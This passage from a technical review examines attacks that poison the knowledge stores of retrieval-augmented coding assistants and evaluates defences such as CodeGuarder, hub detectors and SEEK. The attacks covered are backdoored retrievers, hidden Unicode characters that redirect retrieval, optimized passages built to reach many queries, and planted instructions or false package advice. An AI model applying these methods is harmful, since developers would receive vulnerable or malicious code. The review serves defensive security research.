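Two of these defences flagged more than half of the planted functions, although Li and colleagues describe the attack as practically invisible to them. KillBadCode did so by accident, since it never identified the hidden markers and flagged the same words in a clean store. A maintainer who deleted everything it flagged would still have removed most of the planted code, along with an unknown amount of harmless code. Li and colleagues don't report how many clean functions each tool flagged, so it is impossible to tell whether either result would be useful. A tool that flagged 65 per cent of functions at random would also catch about 65 per cent of the planted ones.

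Deleting the planted functions leaves the backdoor in the retriever, so an attacker could plant new ones that exploit it. Replacing the retriever with a trusted model and rebuilding the index would remove the planted functions' advantage, even if some remained in the store. Checking where a retriever came from therefore seems a better first defence than searching thousands of functions for ten planted ones.

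### RAG-Pull: invisible characters

*RAG-PULL* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) redirects retrieval without changing the retriever, using Unicode characters that most editors do not display. Some retrievers still process these characters, so two pieces of text that look identical to a person can have different embeddings.

The attacker can hide these characters in malicious code, in the developer's request, or in both. To alter a request, they need control of something it passes through, such as a website that improves prompts. The table shows how often the malicious code reached the top five results. The last two columns show how often the model reproduced it when the attacker had altered both the code and the request.

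| Malicious code | Code altered (%) | Request altered (%) | Both altered (%) | Reproduced, one example (%) | Reproduced, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads and runs a script, Python | 17 | 23 | 100 | 98 | 49 |
| Downloads and runs a script, Java | 0 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 9 |
| Runs input as code | 17 | 44 | 100 | 43 | 31 |
| Unsafe password comparison | 2 | 5 | 100 | 68 | 55 |
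| SQL injection | 3 | 2 | 100 | 62 | 55 |
| Unsafe object rebuilding | 3 | 2 | 100 | 62 | 44 |

An attacker who can only publish code is therefore in a weak position. Altering the code alone placed it in the top five results for at most 17 per cent of requests, and the model reproduced it for at most 8 per cent in any test. Some of the retrievals would have happened even without hidden characters. For example, the code that runs its input already matched many requests in its dataset.

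When the attacker altered both texts, the shared hidden characters made the retriever treat them as similar, almost regardless of their meaning. The model was harder to mislead than the retriever, and with five examples in the prompt it usually ignored the Java script downloader, probably because another example suited the task better. The paper's introduction gives a maximum end-to-end success rate of 99.44 per cent, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 98.44 per cent.

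RAG-Pull can be targeted or generalized, depending on which text the attacker alters. An attacker who alters only the code optimises it for a known request, which is targeted poisoning. An attacker who also alters the request can treat any request that passes through their website the same way. This generalized attack doesn't require predicting the request's content, but it requires much more access.

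Another test raises more concern about targeted attacks. Stambolic and colleagues compared safe and vulnerable versions of 239 Java programs that differed only in small parts. The retriever favoured the safe version for about 80 per cent of the original requests. It favoured the vulnerable version in most cases after they hid two or three characters in each request, and about 80 per cent of the time when they hid more.

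Stripping invisible characters before the retriever computes the embeddings stops the attack. A filter that cleans the prompt only after retrieval would be too late, because the retriever would already have chosen the malicious code. Cleaning should cover both requests and stored entries. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji, so Stambolic and colleagues warn against deleting them all. Cleaning only the copies used for searching, and keeping the original text in the store, would limit the harm from deleting legitimate characters.

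Many retrievers may already be safe from this attack because they convert unfamiliar characters into a single "unknown" symbol. Stambolic and colleagues tested only one retriever and one code-writing model. Cleaning text also doesn't protect against vulnerable code that ranks highly because of its own content, including the entries in *CodePoisonRAG*.

### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker misleading a coding assistant by planting documentation or code for it to retrieve. Ye and colleagues knew of none in September 2025. They misled Copilot and Cursor in their own demonstrations but give no success rates for these products.

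The Context7 flaw, which Noma Labs discovered and named ContextCrush, comes closest to a real incident because it affected a widely used service. An attacker could put commands in a library entry's field for advice to AI assistants, and according to NVD, a routine documentation request was enough to trigger them. The security vendor PointGuard AI reported that the company behind Context7 added filtering and other safeguards, and that there was no evidence of real attacks when the flaw became public. The flaw allowed prompt injection through a documentation service, so it does not show that poisoned code examples work in practice.

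Another demonstration, in March 2026, used a method closer to ImportSnare. Context Hub, a service launched by the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, gives coding agents up-to-date documentation written by its community. *New AI Documentation Service Exposes Coders to Poisoning Attack* (2026), a summary of a report by The Register, describes how the researcher Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if poisoned documentation entered the collection. Agents added the false packages from the documentation to developers' projects. Anthropic's more capable Opus model caught some of the attacks, while cheaper models missed nearly all of them. The summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how well current models resist such attacks.

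*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a related threat that does not need a separate knowledge base. The attacker edits a project's setup instructions so that an agent installs a package from the wrong source, under the wrong name or in a vulnerable version. The repository contains no malicious code. Projects often merge documentation changes automatically, and automated build systems may then install the package before anyone reads the change.

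The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attackers are not trying these methods. A flaw copied from a planted function looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and a developer who installs a malicious package may never connect it with a document the assistant retrieved. To confirm an attack, investigators would usually need a record of which entries went into the prompt and would have to show that someone had planted one of them.

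## Text passages built to be retrieved for many queries

The generalized attacker in the 2025 poisoning study only picks from existing vulnerable functions, and the retriever returns each planted function for fewer than one request on average. Research on text search shows that attackers who build their own entries can adjust a passage word by word until the retriever returns it for many different questions. Such attacks exploit *hubness*, the tendency of a few embeddings to be near neighbours of very many others.

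### How one passage can sit close to many queries

*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, counts how often a point $x$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points in a collection $D$:

$$O_k(x) = \#\{\,y \in D \setminus \{x\} : x \in N_k(y)\,\}$$

Every point has $k$ nearest neighbours, so each point appears in an average of $k$ other points' neighbour lists. In high-dimensional data, the number of appearances is often very uneven, with some points appearing in no lists and a few, called hubs, appearing in a great many.

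Suppose three unrelated queries have embeddings at right angles to each other, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each query has a genuine passage whose cosine similarity to it is 0.50. The attacker builds a passage whose embedding points midway between the three queries, in the direction (1, 1, 1). Its similarity to each query is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

| Passage | Query A | Query B | Query C |
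|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, about A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine, about B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Genuine, about C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Attacker's | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The attacker's passage ranks first for all three queries without being a good match for any of them. For $n$ queries that all have the same similarity $c$ to one another, a passage midway between them has a similarity to each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}.$$

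With 100 unrelated queries ($c = 0$), this score is only 0.10, and almost any relevant passage would beat it. With $c = 0.5$, it is 0.71. Genuine passages also tend to score higher when all the embeddings lie close together, so the attacker's passage won't necessarily outrank them, but its score drops much less as it covers more queries.

Hubs also arise without an attacker. In high dimensions, most points can be almost equally far apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that a point slightly nearer the average of the data then becomes the closest neighbour of many others. But according to *GICDM*, points spread evenly over a sphere produce no hubs even in high dimensions, because none is more central than the rest.

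### Passages that reached unseen queries

An influential early attack came from Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Their attacker has the retriever's weights and a sample of queries $Q$, and looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average score:

$$\max_a \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E(q) \cdot E(a)$$

Here $E$ is the embedding. The search starts from an ordinary passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, the attacker's program picks one token, uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. To build several passages, the attacker clusters the queries with k-means and builds one passage per cluster. The resulting passages are mostly gibberish with a few relevant words.

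The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top 20 for queries the attacker had not seen. The queries came from Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and the store held about 2.7 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage (%) | 10 passages (%) | 50 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, trained further on web searches | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
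| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 passages, the attack succeeded against every retriever for at least half the queries. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1 per cent of the questions in a financial collection and 76.1 per cent of the queries in a scientific one.

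Those transfer results, however, are for Contriever alone, which was by far the easiest retriever to attack. It compares embeddings by dot product, which depends on their length as well as direction, so a passage with a very long embedding can score well for almost any query. When Zhong and colleagues capped embedding length, the success rate of 50 passages fell from 99.4 to 0.6 per cent, while retrieval accuracy without an attack fell only from 56.7 to 53.4 per cent. A cap would not protect a retriever that already uses cosine similarity, because that measure ignores length.

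The passages also rarely worked on retrievers other than the one they were built for. They succeeded for less than 0.5 per cent of queries when moved between similar models, and for none when moved to a different model family. The attack failed completely against BM25, even when the researchers optimized passages for it.

Later work has weakened the first of these limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Joint-GCG* that their poisoned documents also work against other retrievers, though their attack mainly plants one document for each known query. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) presents an attack that doesn't need the retriever's weights.

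### How much the attacker knows about the queries

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine retrievers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. All the attackers had the retriever's weights but could not read the store of 8.8 million passages. Each planted passage was a fixed message followed by 100 optimized tokens.

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Queries used for testing | Result |
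|---|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | The same query | Ranked first every time with all nine retrievers |
| Half of a set of queries on one subject, such as Harry Potter | 10 | The other half | In the top ten for more than 50% of queries, on average, with six of the nine |
| 25,000 queries on all kinds of subjects | 100 | About 7,000 others | In the top ten for 5 to 20% of queries with most retrievers |

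The optimization method, GASLITE, changes several tokens per round and rejects changes that would be lost when the attacker saves the passage as text and the retriever tokenizes it again. The 2023 attack lacked this check, which is one reason it did much worse in these tests.

The last row is the closest to generalized poisoning. In a store of only about 12,000 functions, 100 vulnerable functions planted by the clustering attack on code would rank first for roughly 0.4 per cent of requests (calculated). Optimized passages did much better in a store more than 700 times as large, although part of the gap exists because their results count any appearance in the top ten, not only first place.

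Even this attacker, who is supposed to know almost nothing about the test queries, has 25,000 real queries from the same source. Someone attacking a company's code assistant probably wouldn't have anything comparable. However, the passages also worked on other collections, particularly those limited to one subject.

Retrievers that use dot products were generally more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. Among the cosine retrievers, those with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack, as the formula above suggests. E5, which gives even unrelated texts a high similarity, was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, which spreads texts out more evenly. This is a correlation across a handful of models, so crowding may not be the cause. Still, a team choosing a retriever could easily check for crowding by measuring the average similarity of random pairs of entries.

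Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested their passages on a working chat application, OpenWebUI, with the seven Harry Potter novels as its knowledge base. They reused ten passages built from web searches about Harry Potter, each with a negative message about him. The application split the text into chunks, which sometimes mixed a planted passage with part of a novel. A planted passage still reached the prompt for 65 per cent of 20 new questions, and 35 per cent of the answers were negative about Harry Potter.

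### Covering a long list of queries with few passages

In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted 100 passages to target 500 queries. They had the retriever's weights but could not read the texts already in the knowledge base. They first sorted the queries into groups of about five. Each group starts with one random query, and the algorithm repeatedly adds the remaining query that is most similar, on average, to those already in the group.

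K-means produces groups of very different sizes, and a large group is hard to cover with one passage. In two k-means groups with 54 queries in total, the planted passages were retrieved for only 53.7 per cent of the queries. Making the groups equal in size avoids this problem.

Each passage also contains a fixed instruction for the model, such as one to show the user a link. In collections of 3.7 to 47.8 million passages, at least one planted passage reached the prompt for 93.2 per cent of queries on average, and the attack succeeded for 81.2 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 90 per cent, but only HotpotQA, one of the four collections, reached that level in the main results.

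These are success rates on the queries that the attacker optimized for. Geng and colleagues also describe an attacker who must work from a different set of queries, but report no results for this case. Their closest test uses paraphrases of the original queries. With five passages in the prompt, the share of queries that retrieved a planted passage fell from 94.2 to 90.0 per cent on Natural Questions and from 84.4 to 68.8 per cent on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. *UniC-RAG* is therefore better evidence of how little effort targeted poisoning can take than of what an attacker can do without knowing the queries.

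The default retriever was Contriever, which had already proved unusually vulnerable. With two versions of DPR, planted passages reached the top five for 61 and 64 per cent of HotpotQA queries, compared with 99.6 per cent with Contriever.

Retrieving more passages, up to 50, did not help as a defence and made it more likely that a planted one was included. InstructRAG, in which the model explains how the retrieved texts bear on the question before answering, reduced the damage somewhat, but an attack designed to make the system refuse to answer still succeeded for 70.4 per cent of queries.

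### One false rule among sixty

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, attacked a much smaller knowledge base of 60 rules for a simulated military system in which a language model sends drones and ground robots to guard gates. The attacker knows the embedding model, the three categories of rules and the system's usual vocabulary, but not the operators' commands. Each false rule is filled with words common to many commands, such as "gate", "drone" and "perimeter".

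One false rule ranked in the top three results for 17 of 20 commands. A rule picked at random would do so for about one command in 20 (calculated), so the wording helped. But nearly all the commands concerned guarding the same few gates, so this resembles an attack on one subject more than one on arbitrary queries. The researchers also counted a mission as a failure whenever a false rule entered the prompt, whether or not the model obeyed it. Their measurements therefore don't establish their claim that one rule can corrupt mission decisions.

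The CLD-KB defence combines two detectors. The first, a one-class support vector machine, learns the region that genuine rules occupy and flags anything outside it. The second measures the distance from a rule to its nearest neighbour in each of the three categories. A genuine rule is usually much closer to its own category, while a false rule with vocabulary from all three is about equally far from each.

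CLD-KB caught all 24 false rules and flagged no genuine ones. However, Solanki and colleagues chose the second detector's threshold after seeing the gap between the genuine and false rules, so this is not an independent test. They also report one false alarm for the support vector machine on its own. CLD-KB removes a rule if either detector flags it, so it could have avoided that false alarm only if its support vector machine used different settings. An attacker who kept to one category's vocabulary might evade the second detector, but they leave that test to future work.

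### Detecting planted hubs

Gibberish is the easiest sign to look for. A language model can measure a text's *perplexity*, meaning how unexpected its words are, and Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. But Ben-Tov and Sharif could evade such a filter and keep most of their attack's success against E5, either by including fluency in the optimization or by cutting the optimized text to ten tokens. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* notes that surrounding the optimized words with natural text might have a similar effect.

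A filter for unusually long embedding vectors was harder to evade. After Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted their attack to it, planted passages reached the top ten for 9.6 per cent of queries on a subject when the retriever was the version of Contriever trained on web searches. Training the retriever on adversarial documents may also help. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that this reduced attack success without worsening retrieval, but describes the results as preliminary.

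Other detectors look for the hub itself. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that looks for entries whose hubness is far above the median for the store. The scanner also checks whether an entry is retrieved for unrelated groups of queries, and whether it is still retrieved when the queries change slightly. Habler tested it on collections of food photographs, captioned images and financial questions, but not on code.

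A periodic scan leaves a planted entry active until the next scan. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) instead checks each entry before it joins the store. Such a check has to let through genuine documents that suit many queries, including glossaries and, in a code store, probably general utility functions. The paper found no reliable benefit from adjusting the check to each topic, although Habler's scanner includes a similar feature.

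Hub detectors would probably miss the clustering attack on code. Its planted functions are ordinary vulnerable functions, and JINA retrieves each one about as rarely as the clean function it imitates.

### What would have to carry over to code

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a code store with entries optimized to be retrieved for many queries. Ye and colleagues came closest by adding optimized strings to library documentation, but each attack covered requests about a single package. Li and colleagues planted valid code that was retrieved for many requests, but only with a retriever they had tampered with.

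An optimized entry would have to look like working code. An attacker could put unusual words in comments or variable names without changing what the program does, though stripping comments before computing the embeddings would remove the words placed there. Influencing an untampered retriever would probably take many more changes than the hidden marker that Li and colleagues used, and the need to keep the code working would limit those changes. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage begin with a fixed false statement, the success rate of a single passage with Contriever fell from 84.2 to 11.7 per cent. With ten such passages, it was 59.6 per cent.

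The flaw would also have to suit many tasks. An instruction to show a link works whatever the user asks, but an SQL injection flaw is no use in a function that sorts a list. Code that many programs share, such as logging or network requests, would give a flaw more chances to spread, and a malicious package might fit even more programs. In *UniC-RAG*, the model produced a command to install an unauthorized package for 55.0 per cent of HotpotQA queries when the prompt contained five passages. Those queries were general-knowledge questions, and the model might respond differently to a developer's request.

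Finally, the entry would have to get past a re-ranker, which none of the main tests described here included. A passage midway between many queries matches none of them closely, so a re-ranker should often reject it, unlike the task-specific entries that Gadey and colleagues planted. Even without a re-ranker, the model might not copy from a hub, since the 2025 poisoning study suggests that models copy less from loosely related examples. Entries built for one library or one kind of task would more easily reach many requests while still matching each one well.

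## Security knowledge as a defence: CodeGuarder under both attacks

A planted function that works and fits the request is hard to filter out of a code store. CodeGuarder leaves such functions in place and adds advice about likely security flaws to the prompt, so that the model is less likely to copy the planted code. Lin and colleagues published it in April 2025, two months after the 2025 poisoning study, and tested it against both attacks from that study.

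### Turning past vulnerabilities into advice

The advice comes from a security knowledge base that Lin and colleagues built in advance from the 12,053 pairs of flawed and repaired functions in ReposVul. For each pair, they gave a language model (DeepSeek-V3) the public description of the flaw, its CWE type and the changes that repaired it. The model then generated descriptions of the function's purpose, the cause of the flaw and the repair, with short code examples.

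One entry comes from CVE-2012-6538, a flaw in a function that copies a string from one buffer to another. The function used `strcpy`, which does not check whether the text fits, and the repair replaced it with `strncpy`, which takes a size limit. The repair is still imperfect advice because `strncpy` leaves out the end-of-text marker if the text fills the buffer, and code that reads the buffer later may then run past its end.

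CodeGuarder searches the entries by the function's purpose because developers describe what they want their code to do. Vulnerability reports describe what went wrong, so matching developers' requests directly against them would often miss relevant advice. The knowledge base has 15,087 entries, about 59 per cent of them for C. There are more entries than pairs because some flaws have several causes.

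### One request and its advice

A language model first splits each request into sub-tasks, because one function can contain several flaws in different places. The retriever then finds the two entries closest to each sub-task.

Next, CodeGuarder estimates how risky each sub-task is. Every entry has a weight based on how common its kind of flaw was in an earlier study of code from 13 models. Null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, made up 40.24 per cent of the flaws in that study, so an entry about one counts 0.40. Buffer overflows count 0.26, invalid pointers 0.10, reads or writes outside an array 0.09, arithmetic overflows 0.06 and mismanaged resources 0.05. Flaws that are not on the study's list count 0.01. The risk of sub-task $i$ is the sum of the weights of its retrieved entries $S_i$:

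$$W_i = \sum_{s \in S_i} w_s$$

CodeGuarder keeps the five sub-tasks with the highest totals and adds their advice to the prompt, next to the retrieved code.

Suppose a developer asks for a C function that opens a file named by the user, loads task records from it and reports their total running time. The retriever might find these entries:

| Sub-task | Closest entries | Total weight | In the prompt |
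|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate memory for the records | Null pointer, buffer overflow | 0.40 + 0.26 = 0.66 | Yes |
| Copy each task's name | Two on buffer overflow | 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 | Yes |
| Find a record by its number | Null pointer, array bounds | 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49 | Yes |
| Add up the running times | Two on arithmetic overflow | 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Close the file and free the memory | Two on mismanaged resources | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | Yes |
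| Open the file the user named | Two on path traversal | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | No |

The model would get good advice about memory but no warning that the user might name a file outside the intended folder. The weights strongly favour memory errors, which matter most in C and C++. Path traversal, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection each have a weight of 0.01. In a request for a web page, most sub-tasks could have almost the same low total, and the ranking would then be little help in choosing which advice to keep.

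### Which steps help

Lin and colleagues switched off parts of CodeGuarder and measured DeepSeek-V3's security rate. Switching off the step that splits a task into sub-tasks also switches off the ranking step, because it ranks those sub-tasks.

| Version | Clean store | Targeted poisoning | Generalized poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CodeGuarder | 76.36 | 70.22 | 76.42 |
| Without ranking | 74.13 | 68.29 | 74.87 |
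| Without splitting or ranking | 68.61 | 64.04 | 66.25 |

Splitting the request contributed 4 to 9 points, and ranking the sub-tasks contributed about 2. The gain from ranking is doubtful because the full version with a clean store scored 78.28 in the main results but 76.36 elsewhere, a gap about as large as that gain. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since five repeated runs differed by at most 0.38 points.

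More advice sometimes lowered the security rate. CodeLlama's fell from 69.74 per cent with five sub-tasks and two entries for each to 66.35 per cent with nine sub-tasks and three entries for each. DeepSeek-V3 was able to handle slightly more advice and did best with seven sub-tasks. Lin and colleagues chose the final settings using the same benchmark they report results on, so CodeGuarder may look slightly better than it would on new requests.

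### Results on clean and poisoned stores

The main test used requests from CyberSecEval and a clean store of repaired functions from ReposVul. The targeted attack was limited to five poisoned entries per request, and the generalized attack to 10 per cent of the store. The table gives security rates averaged equally across C, C++, Java and Python.

| Model | Clean | Clean, defended | Targeted | Targeted, defended | Generalized | Generalized, defended |
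|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.07 | 74.66 | 50.07 | 67.43 | 58.03 | 75.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.88 | 78.28 | 51.22 | 70.22 | 57.91 | 76.42 |
| CodeLlama | 60.05 | 69.74 | 51.99 | 65.45 | 62.54 | 70.62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.37 | 69.65 | 49.01 | 62.97 | 61.71 | 70.43 |
| Average | 60.84 | 73.08 | 50.57 | 66.52 | 60.05 | 73.20 |

The last figure for DeepSeek-Coder is corrected from the 73.29 that Lin and colleagues print. The model's rates for the four languages average 70.43, and only that value fits the overall average of 73.20.

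The paper reports improvements of 20, 32 and 22 per cent relative to the undefended rates. CodeGuarder raised the security rate by 12 percentage points with the clean store, 16 under targeted poisoning and 13 under generalized poisoning. The generalized attack had done little damage, and without the defence CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder had slightly higher security rates under this attack than with a clean store.

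Models with CodeGuarder wrote safer code under targeted attack than undefended models did with a clean knowledge base. The attack still lowered their average security rate by 6.6 points, compared with 10.3 points without the defence, so CodeGuarder reduced the damage by a little over a third. Most of its benefit came from making code safer whether or not the knowledge base was poisoned.

With the clean store, DeepSeek-V3 gained more than twice as much as DeepSeek-Coder. Lin and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at following instructions, which would also explain why too much advice hurt CodeLlama.

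Some advice carried over to languages that the security knowledge base did not cover. For C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust, the average security rate under targeted poisoning rose from 42.98 to 52.12 per cent. But Rust gained only 2 points, so an assistant for a language with unusual rules probably needs advice written for that language.

CyberSecEval doesn't test whether the programs work, so Lin and colleagues used MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of small programming problems with tests. All four models solved slightly more of these problems when they received security advice. CodeLlama, for example, solved 43.3 per cent of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from 40.9 per cent without the advice. Lin and colleagues report no such tests with a poisoned store.

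### A well-supplied targeted attacker

Both attackers chose from the same 950 vulnerable functions, which came from CyberSecEval, as did the requests. Lin and colleagues avoided ReposVul because using it would have meant that the security knowledge base contained the fixes for the attacker's own code. They acknowledge that this choice makes the attackers slightly more powerful than they would be in practice.

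The targeted attacker's advantage may be more than slight. The published percentages fit a test of 227 C requests and 259 C++ requests (calculated), and the attacker has exactly that many vulnerable functions in each language. Since CyberSecEval's requests are based on flawed open-source code, the attacker probably had the original flawed function behind every C and C++ request. The counts for Java and Python do not match.

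Similarity scores also suggest that the planted code was very close to what the requests described. Lin and colleagues compared the generated programs with the benchmark's reference code on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the defence, the average score rose from 24.08 with a clean store to 28.70 under targeted poisoning.

The generalized attacker chose from the same vulnerable functions but used a worse method. Its clustering method picked functions that resembled typical ReposVul code in the clean store, even if no request needed similar code.

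This attacker could have done much better by planting all 950 functions, which would have fitted within the budget of about 1,205 entries. The store would then have held a close match for nearly every C and C++ request. We would learn little about real attackers from such an attack, but the possibility shows how strongly the results depend on the overlap between the attacker's code and the test. The comparison between the two attacks would be fairer if the vulnerable functions came from a third dataset.

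### A later test with purpose-built entries

Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder against the 85 entries they had built for *CodePoisonRAG*. The table shows how many of the 85 attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder | Success rate with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 | 0.60 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 | 0.71 |

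With CodeGuarder in place, 84 of the 85 planted entries still reached the prompt. CodeGuarder was unlikely to prevent this, because it adds advice rather than removing code.

CodeGuarder's relative effect was similar in both studies for the two models they shared, although these results look much worse than the earlier ones. Under Lin and colleagues' targeted attack, it reduced the share of insecure programs by 28 per cent for CodeLlama and 27 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder. Against the purpose-built *CodePoisonRAG*, it reduced the number of successful attacks by 24 and 25 per cent respectively (all calculated). *CodePoisonRAG* succeeded much more often without the defence, so removing a quarter of its successes still left a large number. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

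Some of the remaining flaws would probably have appeared without the attack, since Code Llama's count was 25 even with clean examples and no defence. Gadey and colleagues give no figure for CodeGuarder with clean examples, so it is unclear how many of the 60 remaining successes were due to the planted code.

They suggest that a model may mention the danger or add a superficial check and still keep the unsafe path from input to output. The similarity scores are compatible with this. With CodeGuarder, the similarity of Code Llama's programs to the planted code fell only from 0.62 to 0.50. The exact success rates depend on the judge. With the defence, Qwen's rate was 40 per cent under the first judge and 61 per cent under the second, DeepSeek-Coder, but the defence lowered the rate by about 40 points under both.

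CodeGuarder also makes the assistant slower. The average request took 9.2 seconds instead of 5.2 and used 2,236 tokens instead of 1,238.

### Uneven protection

Lin and colleagues also measured the share of DeepSeek-V3's flaws that CodeGuarder prevented for each type of weakness. The last column of the table gives the number of successful attacks in *CodePoisonRAG* without and with the defence, summed over its three models.

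| Weakness | Prevented, clean (%) | Prevented, targeted (%) | Prevented, generalized (%) | *CodePoisonRAG* successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing outside a buffer (CWE-119) | 89 | 79 | 100 | 15 to 7 |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 100 | 50 | 50 | Not tested |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 40 | 44 | 47 | 15 to 10 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 38 | 41 | 39 | 30 to 26 |
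| Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 40 | 39 | 36 | Not tested |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 35 | 40 | 35 | 23 to 12 |
| Passwords or keys in the code (CWE-798) | 31 | 26 | 47 | Not tested |
| Rebuilding objects from untrusted data (CWE-502) | 53 | 12 | 16 | 15 to 12 |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 27 | 20 | 31 | 30 to 21 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 18 | 29 | 27 | Not tested |
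| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 14 | 4 | 7 | 27 to 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 25 to 15 |

Both studies had their best results on buffer errors. C programmers have well-known replacements for the code that causes these errors, and the knowledge base has more advice for C than for any other language.

The poor result for cross-site scripting is based on only 13 flaws across the three conditions, all in JavaScript, and the security knowledge base had no JavaScript entries. CodeGuarder did better against this weakness in *CodePoisonRAG*'s Java tasks. The low weight for path traversal may have kept useful advice out of the prompt, although CodeGuarder prevented command injection, which has the same weight, far more often.

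For object rebuilding, CodeGuarder prevented 53 per cent of the flaws with a clean store but only 12 per cent under targeted poisoning. The model may have followed the planted example instead of the advice. Lin and colleagues do not report how many flaws of each type they found, so some of these percentages may be based on only a few programs.

### If the advice itself is false

In both tests of CodeGuarder, the attacker could poison the code store but not the security knowledge base. An attacker who could plant false advice there could exploit several features of the design.

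CodeGuarder retrieves only two entries for each sub-task, so two false entries that matched a common sub-task, such as copying a string, could replace all the genuine advice about it. The CWE label also determines an entry's weight, whatever the entry recommends. In the worked example, two false entries labelled as null-pointer errors would raise the sub-task of opening the file from 0.02 to 0.80. That sub-task would move to the top of the list and push the advice about closing the file out of the prompt.

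The prompt also presents the entries as potential vulnerabilities and ways to prevent them, which could make the model more likely to follow their advice. In *CodePoisonRAG*, false safety comments in the planted code made almost no difference. False claims might have more effect when presented as official advice, but neither study tested this.

Getting false advice into the knowledge base would probably be harder than publishing a flawed function, because each entry starts from a public vulnerability and its repair. An attacker would have to tamper with the dataset or get a misleading repair into it. The attacker could also tamper with the retriever, since CodeGuarder uses the same embedding model to search for code and for advice.

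### How other systems choose their sources

SOSecure takes its advice from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where anyone can post. According to *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026), it selects only posts that contain security-related keywords and have at least one upvote on the answer or one of its comments. After the model writes its code, the system uses BM25 to find posts about similar code and prompts the model to decide whether to revise anything.

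An attacker could very easily get a single upvote. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn don't treat upvotes as proof that advice is correct, and they kept the filter loose to avoid losing useful warnings. The main safeguard against bad advice is therefore the model, which the prompt allows to leave its code unchanged.

In a test with 240 flawed Python programs from real conversations, GPT-4 removed 96.7 per cent of the known flaws when it saw the posts, compared with 41.2 per cent when it revised its code without them. Some posts about encrypted connections recommended protocol versions that have since become obsolete, although nobody had planted those posts as an attack. The model then only partly fixed the settings, evidently because it did not fully correct for the outdated advice.

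*SOSecure* (2025), the first paper on the system, presents continual updates from new discussions as an advantage. These updates would keep the advice current, but they would also give attackers an ongoing chance to add to it.

In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) use a narrower source of 704 known vulnerabilities and their fixes, taken from the training data of an earlier secure-coding system. They sort the vulnerabilities by CWE type. GPT-4o then summarises them in small batches and summarises the summaries until each type has one set of guidelines. A separate program cuts the code examples down to the lines that matter for security.

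Summarising could dilute a single false repair, at least for a type of flaw with many genuine repairs. But if the false lesson survived, it would become part of the guidelines for every request involving that type. A security team could reduce this risk by reading all the guidelines, which would take far less work than reviewing CodeGuarder's 15,087 entries because there is only one set of guidelines per type.

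*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from the *CodePoisonRAG* group, selects its examples most strictly. It also starts from ReposVul but keeps only 964 examples of vulnerabilities and fixes, although it may count examples differently from CodeGuarder. It discards incomplete or ambiguous records, and a language model rejects any example in which it can't reliably identify the change that fixed the flaw. CodeGuarder's paper describes no comparable step.

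SEEK also searches differently from CodeGuarder, which may retrieve advice about code that does a similar job but has different security risks. To avoid this, SEEK uses one language model to predict which weaknesses the requested code might have, then searches only those weaknesses and more specific versions of them. Another model then removes irrelevant or misleading results.

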